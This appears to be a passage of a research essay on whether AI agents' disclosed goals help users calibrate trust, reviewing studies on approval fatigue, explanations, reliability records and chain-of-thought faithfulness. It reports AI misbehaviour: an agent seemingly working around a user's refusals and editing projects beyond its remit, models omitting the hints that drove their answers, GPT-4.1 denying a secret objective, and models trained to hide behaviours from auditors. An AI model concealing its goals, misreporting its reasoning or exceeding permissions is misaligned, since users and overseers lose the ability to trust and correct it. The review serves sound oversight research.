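Research at Apple suggests that users want to be consulted selectively. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a researcher secretly plays the part of the machine. In 90-minute sessions, 20 people used a chat window to give the supposed agent tasks in holiday booking and online shopping. The researchers deliberately included ambiguous requests, errors and high risks in the tasks.

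Mobile Marketing Reads' *Apple study finds users want AI agents that explain themselves* reports that participants wanted to understand what the agent was doing but not to supervise every click. They wanted more explanation and checkpoints on unfamiliar websites, and fewer interruptions in routine tasks. They expected the agent to ask before making purchases, changing payment details or contacting other people. They also preferred it to ask when several options fitted their request, and they quickly lost trust when it silently made an assumption. These findings come from watching participants and asking for their thoughts, so they can't show how much trust a particular checkpoint adds.

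Asking about an ambiguous request can uncover a goal that a payment prompt would not. If the Lisbon assistant finds a cheap flight at six in the morning and a more expensive one at noon, asking which the user prefers may reveal that they want to arrive rested, and the assistant can then work with that goal. A prompt such as "Pay 90 euros?" shows the user the result of the assistant's assumption but not the assumption itself.

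The timing of checkpoints also matters. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end. An early mistake can affect later steps, and a user who finds it only at the end may have to start again.

### Approving without reading

People who get permission requests all day don't always read them. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them, and 21 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One participant complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click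 something."

These are self-reports, and people probably overstate their diligence. Respondents' answers also seem somewhat inconsistent, since 73 per cent believed they fully understood how their agents behaved, but 63 per cent sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed.

Salerno and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic presents this as a sign of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after too many requests. It introduced a feature called Auto Mode partly to reduce the problem.

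The approval rate doesn't show how many people approve without reading. Suppose two developers each receive 100 requests, five of them harmful. One reads carefully and might refuse the five harmful requests and two harmless ones. The other clicks almost at random and might refuse seven harmless requests and approve all five harmful ones. Both have an approval rate of 93 per cent. As with trust in plans, a single average doesn't capture the difference, and the useful measure is how often people approve requests they should refuse.

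An experiment by Ting Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, comes closer to measuring this. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Yan compared having users approve each action, having a model review actions automatically, and having users write rules in advance about which consequences to allow. User-written rules blocked the least overreach. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the day, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

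Writing rules takes more involvement than clicking on prompts and gives users a kind of control that prompts don't. In this experiment it still led to less protection, because it depended on the same hurried decisions. Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between burdensome approvals and leaving the decisions to a language model.

In the survey, though, 77 per cent of practitioners said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain higher privileges, and 64 per cent did so when a request was unexpected. They were also more willing to grant access to a limited area or in an isolated environment. A prompt about an unusual and important action can therefore get close attention, but each routine prompt a designer adds may make that less likely. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also show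 whether an action can be undone.

They warn against treating repeated approvals as a record of what the user wants. A person may click "allow" because they agree, are tired or have a deadline. Approvals can therefore mislead an agent about its user's goals, just as past bookings can. This is a particular danger for agents that use past approvals to learn when to stop asking.

### Refusing an action but keeping the goal

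Refusing an action can leave the user as uncertain as approving one. One interviewee was using Codex to fix a software bug, in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals.

The agent may have found an acceptable alternative, as Salerno and colleagues point out, but the interviewee couldn't tell. The refusals had ruled out particular means but left the goal unchanged, so the agent would look for other means. Whether that is helpful depends on why the user refused. A traveller who turns down a payment of 120 euros may want a cheaper flight, a different card or no trip at all, and the refusal alone doesn't show which.

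Permission can also cover more than the user intended. Another interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well. Narrower permissions would have prevented this, but the user would have had to foresee the problem.

Salerno and colleagues propose that tools let users refuse a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, a user could forbid any solution that requires their password, instead of only blocking access to one password file. Designers could also show the goal in the approval prompt, as in "Pay 90 euros, because you want the lowest advertised fare." The user would then see the agent's stated goal just before an important action, when practitioners say they are most attentive, and could correct the goal instead of only stopping the payment.

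## What goal disclosure does to users' trust

An approval prompt that shows the agent's goal lets the user correct it. Showing the goal may also make the user more likely to click "allow", whatever the goal is. The argument's fifth premise is that users adjust their trust to fit what they learn. A rise in trust after disclosure supports that premise only if users learned something that justifies it.

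### What a goal tells the user about an agent

Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust in automation. Performance is what the system does and how well, including its record so far. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the task. Purpose is why the system exists and what its designers meant it to do.

When a goal is disclosed, users mainly learn about the agent's purpose, though not all of it, because the goal of one task may leave out the designers' wider aims. They also learn a little about its process, such as which price it compares, and almost nothing about its performance.

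Two assistants booking the flight to Lisbon could fail in different ways. The first has the right goal, the lowest total price with a suitcase, but often misreads the airlines' baggage tables and picks the wrong flight. The second reads every table correctly but has the wrong goal, the lowest advertised fare. Disclosure works well for the second assistant because the user can spot and correct the goal before the first booking. With the first assistant, the user sees the goal they wanted but nothing about the misread tables. A user who takes the right goal as a sign of a good assistant may stop checking its bookings, the only place where the errors show.

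That kind of spillover is plausible because people's trust in machines seems to depend heavily on competence. *Trust in automation. Part II* reports two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated industrial process. Their trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. If the same is true of AI agents, a goal display that raises overall trust may do so partly by making the agent look more competent.

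### Why measures of trust disagree

Researchers mainly measure trust by asking people about it, counting how often people rely on the system, or checking whether people trust the system when they should.

Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure trust, but they don't all measure the same thing. Many researchers use one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. According to an expert review in the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of human-robot interaction questionnaires, its developers tested single words and then turned them into statements without reporting how, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* compares this questionnaire with one that Chancey and colleagues adapted to Lee and See's framework, and finds the two only weakly related. Performance, process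 and purpose come out as separate factors in the second questionnaire. This makes it the better choice for studying goal disclosure, since researchers can see whether a display changed only people's view of the agent's purpose or also their view of its skill.

Researchers can measure reliance by what people do with a system's advice. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, counted how often people changed their own prediction to match a model's and asked them how much they trusted it. Both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could change depending on what they observed.

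Calibration measures how closely users' trust matches the agent's actual success in each case. Trust ratings and reliance can both rise without changing calibration, because calibration depends on which cases users trust the agent more in. Ratings and reliance can also change by different amounts, since reliance depends on more than trust.

Suppose an agent does 100 tasks, 70 of them well and 30 badly, and users decide for each task whether to trust it. In this invented example, disclosing the agent's goal has the following effect:

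| | Before disclosure | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Good tasks on which users trust the agent (of 70) | 50 | 68 |
| Bad tasks on which users trust the agent (of 30) | 10 | 27 |
| All tasks on which users trust the agent | 60 | 95 |
| Tasks on which trust matches the result | 70 | 71 |

The last row measures calibration by adding the good tasks on which users trusted the agent to the bad ones on which they didn't. The total rises from 70 (50 + 20) before disclosure to 71 (68 + 3) afterwards, and someone who trusted the agent on everything would score 70. Users also trust the agent on 27 failures after disclosure, up from 10. A report of the experiment could still present disclosure as a success, because reliance rose by more than half and calibration improved slightly.

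Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution fell after disclosure. Before disclosure, users trusted the agent on 71 per cent of the good tasks and 33 per cent of the bad ones, a gap of 38 points. Afterwards, they trusted it on 97 per cent of the good tasks and 90 per cent of the bad ones, a gap of 7 points.

With disclosure, users trust 18 more successes but also 17 more failures, so they are better off only if a trusted failure does less than about 1.06 times as much harm as a trusted success does good. That may be true of a restaurant booking that the user can cancel, but it is unlikely for a non-refundable ticket. Researchers should therefore report trust in good and bad cases separately, as He and colleagues' scores for individual plans allow.

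### Robots that adopt their partner's values

The clearest evidence that an agent's goals affect trust comes from an experiment that didn't display those goals to users. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and colleagues had 54 students at the University of Michigan search a simulated town for gunmen. Before each of 40 sites, an agent recommended either sending in an armoured robot first or going straight in. Using the robot took about 15 seconds, but participants who met a gunman without it lost health. The quality of a recommendation therefore depended on how much the participant cared about health compared with time.

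Each participant completed three missions, each with a different kind of agent. One assumed that the participant shared its priorities. Another learned the participant's priorities and used them to predict the participant's behaviour and trust, but kept pursuing its own priorities. The third learned and adopted the participant's priorities. After every site, participants rated their trust on a slider.

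In the first experiment, with 30 people, the learning agents started from a good estimate of what people like them wanted, based on earlier data. Average trust was 0.73, 0.71 and 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no significant differences. In the second, with 24 people, they started without such an estimate:

| Second experiment | Assumed shared priorities | Learned priorities but kept its own | Adopted the participant's priorities |
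|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the agent (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Team performance (0 to 100) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Adopting people's priorities raised trust, intention to rely and actual reliance, and lowered frustration. Performance scores didn't differ significantly. They combined the health and time left at the end, weighted by the priorities each participant had stated beforehand. With only 24 people and randomly placed gunmen, the experiment could have missed a real improvement, but it doesn't show that trust rose because results got better.

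People may instead have trusted the agent because it recommended what they were already inclined to do. That would be reasonable to the extent that the agent shared their priorities. But an agent could gain the same trust by echoing a participant's hunches about where the gunmen were, which is a matter of fact rather than values. The experiment didn't include such an agent.

In the first experiment, two measures of trust gave different results. Participants followed 36 of 40 recommendations from each agent, the one that adopted their priorities and the one that assumed it shared them. Yet they said they were less willing to rely on the adapting agent in future (3.70 against 4.34). Bhat and colleagues suggest that its small adjustments made it seem less predictable. Agents with revisable goals could have the same problem, since each revision may bring the goal closer to what the user wants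 but make the agent's next action harder to predict.

These participants received recommendations and saw the outcomes, but were not told the agent's priorities. The experiment supports the idea that people come to trust an agent that acts on goals matching their own, but it can't show that being told about the goals has the same effect.

### Explaining a plan or offering to revise it

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, compared explanation with revision and checked whether people could tell good plans from bad. Thirty people recruited online judged plans for a robot that uses two grippers to carry balls between rooms. Each person saw two plans from each of four planners. One planner was a classical planning program and was always right. The other three used the language model GPT-4o, and each got one of its two plans wrong. Of these three,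 one gave only the plan, one added explanations, and one let participants choose between two lines of the plan and then rewrote everything from the chosen line onwards.

| Planner | Plans judged correctly (of 2) | Trust at the end (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Classical program | 1.76 | 6.27 |
| Language model | 1.52 | 3.85 |
| Language model with explanation | 1.76 | No significant difference from the plain language model |
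| Language model with revision | 1.38 | 4.45 |

Explanations significantly improved people's judgements but not their trust. This is a good result, because the explained planner was wrong as often as the plain one, so people had no reason to trust it more overall. Revision led to higher trust and poorer judgements, although neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suspect that some participants assumed a planner would correct itself once they could revise the plan. But the same model wrote the new version, with no guarantee that it would be better.

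The benefit of explanations is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers wrote them by hand and stated in each one whether the plan was right. Participants also decided whether to accept the plain language model's plans before learning if they were correct, but decided on explained plans after reading the explanation. With explanations, they had effectively been given the answer, yet they still got 12 per cent of the decisions wrong. A language model might not detect the faults in its own plan, so the study doesn't show whether explanations written by the model would help.

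### Disclosing a system's limitations

If explanations can improve judgement by pointing out errors, a designer might tell users in advance where a system is weak. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a preregistered study of 418 people in the United Kingdom. The system was an image classifier that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, so it had no goals to negotiate and took no actions. Participants judged 15 of its predictions, each shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the image areas that influenced the result.

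Before the participants began, one group saw no example predictions. Three other groups saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin was the same. The researchers also divided the cases into five sets, with the classifier performing better on some than others, and assigned each participant to one set.

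People who learned about this weakness trusted the predictions more than people who had seen no examples (about 0.73 versus 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1). The candour itself may have reassured them, since admitting a weakness would normally reduce trust. But a longer introduction of any kind could also explain the increase, because the group that saw the same two examples without the warning didn't differ significantly from the group that got it. The groups also didn't differ on a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole, once the researchers had adjusted for pre-existing differences between people.

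Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people encountered mattered far more than what they were told. The set of cases accounted for an average of 31 per cent of the variation in how well calibrated people's case-by-case trust was, while the introductions added 3 per cent. Part of that difference arises because the researchers measured calibration as the distance between a person's trust and the classifier's performance on the cases that person saw. If everyone gave a trust rating of 0.7, only those who saw the classifier succeed 70 per cent of the time would count as perfectly calibrated.

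The set of cases explained only 0.2 per cent of the variation in people's questionnaire scores, but 12 per cent of the variation in calibration calculated from those scores. When trust in individual predictions was not compared with performance, the cases explained 6 per cent of its variation and the introductions another 5 per cent. So experience mattered, but perhaps not much more than the introduction.

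People didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. Their ratings of trust in a prediction correlated strongly with their estimates of its accuracy (0.87). If people don't separate the two when they answer, a designer can't learn from a single question about trust whether a goal display has changed their view of the agent's purpose or of its accuracy.

### Reasons without content

The idea that any reason might reassure people predates AI agents. In a well-known experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. When the favour was small, 60 per cent agreed if the researcher gave no reason, and 94 per cent agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93 per cent also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copying machine.

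Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested explanations in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people planned meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and who liked salad least of all foods. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

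Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten given empty explanations and all ten given real ones. Eight people given empty explanations and six given real ones felt that they had understood how the system processed the data. The explanations also affected what people chose. Nobody without them picked the salad, but four people in each of the other two groups did.

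The groups were too small for statistical tests, and Eiband and colleagues only describe the results. Their empty explanations also had some content. In one, participants read that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. That gives no real reason, but it does make a claim about the result, and the four people who chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have believed the claim rather than been reassured by the word "because".

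Later results show that people don't accept just any explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, had people guess whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Those given plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's prediction were less likely to follow it. In an image-classification experiment, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A bad explanation can therefore reduce confidence in a good system, and a sensible-sounding goal statement could increase confidence in a bad one.

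### Telling information from reassurance

Trust may rise after goal disclosure because users learned something that justifies it, or because being given reasons reassured them. Comparing people who see a goal with people who see none can't distinguish these causes, since both would raise trust when the goal is good. Eiband and colleagues recommend using an explanation with no information as the comparison. For goals, an experiment also needs an agent that truthfully discloses a bad goal.

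Such an experiment could use the Lisbon assistant. First, everyone watches it book several trips without a suitcase. On these trips the lowest advertised fare is also the lowest total price, so assistants with either goal choose the same flights and participants see identical results. They then decide whether to let it book a trip with a suitcase. The two explanations lead to different predictions about how disclosure would change their trust, compared with seeing no goal:

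| What participants see | If they learn from the goal | If any reason reassures them |
|---|---|---|
| "I am working towards your travel goal" | No change | Trust rises |
| "Goal: lowest total price", which is true | Trust rises | Trust rises |
| "Goal: lowest advertised fare", which is true | Trust falls | Trust rises |

Both effects could occur together. If the empty statement raised trust by one point and the right goal raised it by one and a half, reassurance would account for about two thirds of the right goal's effect. Researchers could also vary the assistant's skill, for instance by making some versions misread dates, and ask people about its competence separately from its purpose. If seeing the right goal also made people more confident that the assistant would read dates correctly, they would be drawing a conclusion that the goal doesn't support.

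None of the studies above tested an agent that truthfully disclosed a bad goal. Bhat and colleagues varied the agent's priorities but didn't display them, while the planner study varied what people were told about a plan but kept the goal the same.

### Records of what agents have done

To judge an agent's competence, users could look at its measured record instead of relying on its own account. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) developed twelve measures for such a record, covering four properties: whether an agent behaves consistently when it repeats a task, handles changes in wording and faulty tools, predicts when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it does fail. They applied the measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and τ-bench, a simulated customer-service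 test.

Their measure of consistent outcomes shows what an ordinary success rate leaves out. Each agent attempts every task five times, and if p is its rate of success on a task, its consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds all five times scores 1, but so does one that fails all five times, so the measure has to be read together with accuracy. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36, because a user can't count on the next attempt. Rabanser and colleagues found that even recent models were only modestly consistent, and overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years.

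They also asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task, which in effect tests its account of its own performance. Recent models' ratings match their average success rates better than earlier models' ratings did. But on GAIA, the models didn't get noticeably better at rating their successes higher than their failures, and some of the newest got worse. In the example of 100 tasks, an agent could report 70 per cent confidence on every task and be perfectly calibrated on average, without helping the user find any of the 30 failures.

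A record that gives only an average has the same weakness. A user who learns that an agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time may trust it on everything, including the 30 tasks in every 100 that it fails. Breaking the record down by type of task could help much more. Suppose that 60 of the 100 tasks are direct flights and 40 are trips with connections, and that the agent books 57 of the direct flights and 13 of the connecting trips correctly. A user who trusts it only with direct flights trusts it on 60 tasks, the same number as before disclosure in the earlier example, but only 3 of those are failures. Trust then matches the result on 84 tasks instead of 70.

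It is uncertain whether real users would benefit this much, since Rabanser and colleagues had no human participants. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that people consider a stated accuracy figure but also weigh it against what they see. A benchmark record may also be a poor guide to a user's own tasks, and it can contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24.

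A detailed record is still a better basis for trusting an agent's competence than the agent's description of itself, because it comes from repeated attempts that somebody else has scored. It is much less useful for checking the agent's purpose. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still pursue goals that don't match the user's intent. For example, the assistant that looks for the lowest advertised fare would earn an excellent record on any test where no traveler has to pay for luggage.

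## Whether the stated goal is the one that drives the agent

The argument's second premise is that the goal shown is the one that drives the agent. Establishing this requires comparing the agent's stated goal with the choices it makes. A good record or a close look at the screen cannot establish it.

### Two tests of a stated goal

A faithful statement of an agent's goal should let people predict what the agent will do in new cases. Someone who knows that the agent wants the lowest total price, and who can see the fares and baggage fees, should be able to say which flight it will book. Testing this requires cases where rival goals lead to different choices, such as a trip with a suitcase, where the flight with the lowest fare may not have the lowest total price.

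The statement should also be right about what doesn't matter. "Lowest total price" implies that the airline's name and the order of the search results are irrelevant. If a tester changes one of these and leaves the prices alone, the agent should make the same choice.

An agent can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose its stated goal is to book the cheapest flight, but it picks a favoured airline whenever that airline's fare is within ten euros of the cheapest. The stated goal would predict most of its bookings, but swapping the airlines' names on close fares would reveal the preference. An agent with the same stated goal that always booked the most expensive flight would fail the prediction test badly but pass the name test, because swapping the names wouldn't change which fare it chose.

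### Where the statement comes from

A planning system takes a goal formula as input to its search and accepts only plans that achieve it. If the screen shows that same formula, the stated goal is the one that drives the search. The formula can still be wrong if a person or a language model mistranslated the user's words.

A language model has no separate slot that holds its goal. It produces the sentence "I am looking for the lowest price" the same way it chooses a flight. Developers can write a goal into the model's instructions, but that goal is one influence among many, including everything the model picked up in training. The model's own statement becomes part of the text it works from, so it may also affect later choices, though the design doesn't guarantee that.

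*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a formal program, which then produces the answer. The steps shown are therefore the ones that produced the answer. The method only works for tasks that can be written as such a program, which excludes much of what people ask LLM agents to do.

### Swapping the airline's name

Suppose an LLM agent says it chooses flights by price, and a tester checks this with 40 pairs of trials. Both trials in a pair offer the same two flights at the same prices and times, but the airline names are swapped in the second. The agent picks a different flight in 12 of the 40 pairs. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the tester also runs 40 pairs without a swap, and the choice changes in 2 of them.

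The choice changed in 30 per cent of pairs with a swap and 5 per cent of pairs without one. If the name made no difference, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. The name almost certainly affects the agent's choices, so its stated goal, "I choose by price", is at best incomplete.

Despite this result, the agent may decide most cases by price. The name may also have influenced it in the other 28 pairs without changing its choice, since a slight preference for one airline wouldn't overcome a difference of 80 euros. The tester should check the prices in the 12 pairs where the choice changed, because if both flights cost the same, an agent that used the name to break the tie would not have contradicted its statement.

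The reason for the effect is also unknown. The model may have learned from its training text that one airline charges for suitcases, and may be using the airline's name as a proxy for that fee. It may favour names it has encountered more often, or someone may have instructed it to prefer one. None of the 12 changes shows that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

A follow-up could vary the price gap. If the agent keeps choosing one airline until its flight costs 15 euros more than the other airline's, the name counts for about 15 euros in the agent's choices. That figure would be more useful to a traveller than knowing only that the statement is unfaithful, because some travellers would accept the preference and others would want it removed.

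### Reasoning that leaves out what decided the answer

Researchers have run tests much like this on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question and, if the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In an experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), which Young summarises, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. When further training led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so in less than 2 per cent of cases. The chains of thought that left out the hint were also longer than the others, so users can't take detail as a sign of candour.

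Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, on 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, excluding the few where the only hint was the order of the options. A language model then judged whether the reasoning included an acknowledgement that the answer depended on the hint. The average rate of acknowledgement was 69.7 per cent, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

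| Hint | Cases in which the answer switched | Hint acknowledged, according to the judge | According to keywords and a panel of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's data tags | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
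| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The results of the two scoring methods differ most for the professor hint. The keyword method counted any mention of what the professor believed, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. If a model wrote "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then arrived at B, the keyword method would count it, but the judge might not. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here against 39 per cent in the earlier experiment, a difference Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. These percentages depend too much on the method to be treated as fixed properties of a model.

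Young's design also lacks the control used in the airline test, because each model answered each question only once without a hint. A model that would have changed its answer anyway is counted as influenced by the hint, and as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint, even though that omission is accurate. This error would matter most for the hint about an earlier conversation. Each hint appeared in 5,976 runs. If models switched to the hinted answer by chance in 2 per cent of those runs, about 120 cases would be misclassified, which is nearly a fifth of the 650 in the first row but under 4 per cent of the 3,232 in the last.

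Judging by keywords alone, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93 per cent of the chains of thought and none of the answers. Young takes this as suppression, but the prompt had asked the models to select an answer, not to justify it. Either way, a user who reads only the answer misses what the reasoning would have shown.

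Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave something out without being unfaithful. Any short account of a complicated process must omit a lot, but it can still be true. To check this, they took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many settings the answer then changed in more than 20 per cent of cases, so the written reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it omitted the hint.

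The researchers also had small models answer each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. For hints in data tags or visual markers, extra attempts made little difference. The researchers conclude that models often fail to mention the professor's opinion because their explanations are incomplete. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13 per cent of its explanations would also have about a 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, and a user normally gets one explanation.

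Whether an agent's account of its goal is incomplete or false matters for judging the model, but it matters less to a traveller using the agent to book a flight. "I chose this flight for its price" may be partly true, but if the airline's name decided the choice, the traveller doesn't learn about the one influence worth correcting.

A model's reasoning may also become less revealing as models improve. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

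### Values in words and values in choices

The hint experiments concern single answers. Other researchers have asked whether a model's general statements about its values predict its choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows two terms from economics. Stated preferences are the principles a model expresses when asked in the abstract, and revealed preferences are the pattern in its decisions in concrete situations.

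In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the values GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated with the values their choices favored. They asked the models which of two values mattered more, for every pair from a list of 16. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which each option served different values, and ranked the values by how often the models chose the options that served them. Privacy ranked 14th in both models' stated preferences and first in their choices.

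The correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. With only 16 values, both figures are compatible with no relation. They show that the stated ranking was a poor guide to what the models prefer, but not that the models prefer the opposite of what they state.

Part of the mismatch came from how the questions were asked. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract. Leaving out those answers raised the correlation between stated values and choices in dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one large model, Llama-3.1-405B. Apparently, forcing the model to choose between values when it had no firm preference had added noise. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so almost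 every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions to see whether the model would follow it. This seldom brought choices closer to the ranking and often moved them further away, with the Claude models consistently doing worse. A designer who has an agent state its goal and then adds that statement to its instructions can't assume that the agent will act on the goal.

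The result may be less discouraging for a flight assistant than it sounds. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which the same technique improved agreement by about 23 per cent with three values but only about 4 per cent with six. One concrete goal is probably easier to follow than a ranking of 16 abstract values. The dilemmas were also imaginary, so the test measured models' answers about what they would do, not actions such as booking a flight.

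### What a model can know about itself

A model can report its operative goal accurately only if something connects the report to the goal. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) gives some evidence of such a connection. Its researchers trained models on example decisions that followed randomly chosen weights. A model might learn from examples alone to count price three times as heavily as journey time. When asked how heavily they weighed each attribute, the models gave informative reports, and training made these reports more accurate. The improvement extended to weights the researchers hadn't instilled.

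A model might report its preferences correctly by inferring them as an observer would, without looking inward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore considers whether a model has information about itself that an outsider with the same behavioural data lacks, and describes the evidence as mixed. It cites an experiment by Song and colleagues in which models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

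A more direct method is to insert the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a model and ask whether it notices anything unusual. In at least some trials, the models could describe the inserted concept. When the concept was capital letters, one model reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models have a limited form of introspective awareness, but warns that the experimental setting is unlike any in which models are normally used.

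The wording of a question can greatly change what a model reports about itself. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), when a model was asked plainly whether someone had planted a concept in it, the probability of a "yes" was 0.3 per cent with a planted concept and 0.2 per cent without one. When the question also explained how a model might access its earlier internal states, the probability of a correct "yes" rose to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model may therefore hold information about itself that it doesn't report when asked only "What is your goal?"

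### Goals that an agent conceals

A model sometimes denies having a goal that it was explicitly given. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 ordinary tasks along with secret instructions. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors using only American Airlines, although that airline's flights were far more expensive, and keep this restriction confidential. When the researchers later asked whether it had a hidden objective, GPT-4.1 said no.

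They then trained the model on 770 short examples in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. No example mentioned hidden objectives, but the retrained model admitted to them almost every time. On a scale that combines the share of hidden objectives caught with the share of detections that were correct, the score rose from 0 to 0.98. When questioned further, the model revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

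After retraining, the model was honest about its goal when questioned, but it still carried out its secret instructions about as often as before, so a traveller who never asked would have paid just as much.

The model could read these objectives in its instructions. A goal that a model acquires in training is not stored as a sentence and may be harder to find. Marks and colleagues (2025) recovered only partial hints of a hidden objective by writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue it.

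Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained each language model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Some models learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, for 56 models in total. An AI agent questioned each model repeatedly and submitted ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

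With an ordinary chat window, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent on average. Its success rates were above 80 per cent on models that had learned from documents, but it helped little with those that had learned from sample conversations and received the more effective training against confession. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in a different set of models.

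The automated investigator was allowed a generous ten guesses and questioned the model far more persistently than someone booking a flight would. It also started with the information that there was something to find, so its success rates don't show how often it would report hidden behaviour in a model that had none. If such an investigator, working through a chat window, misses the hidden behaviour in most attempts, asking an assistant about its goals is a weak safeguard against one that conceals them.

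### Showing users what is inside the model

A display could show measurements of the agent's internal activity instead of the agent's own account. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tried this in *Neural Transparency* with 80 people who wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. They measured personality traits rather than goals, but the same question arises of whether what users see is what drives the agent.

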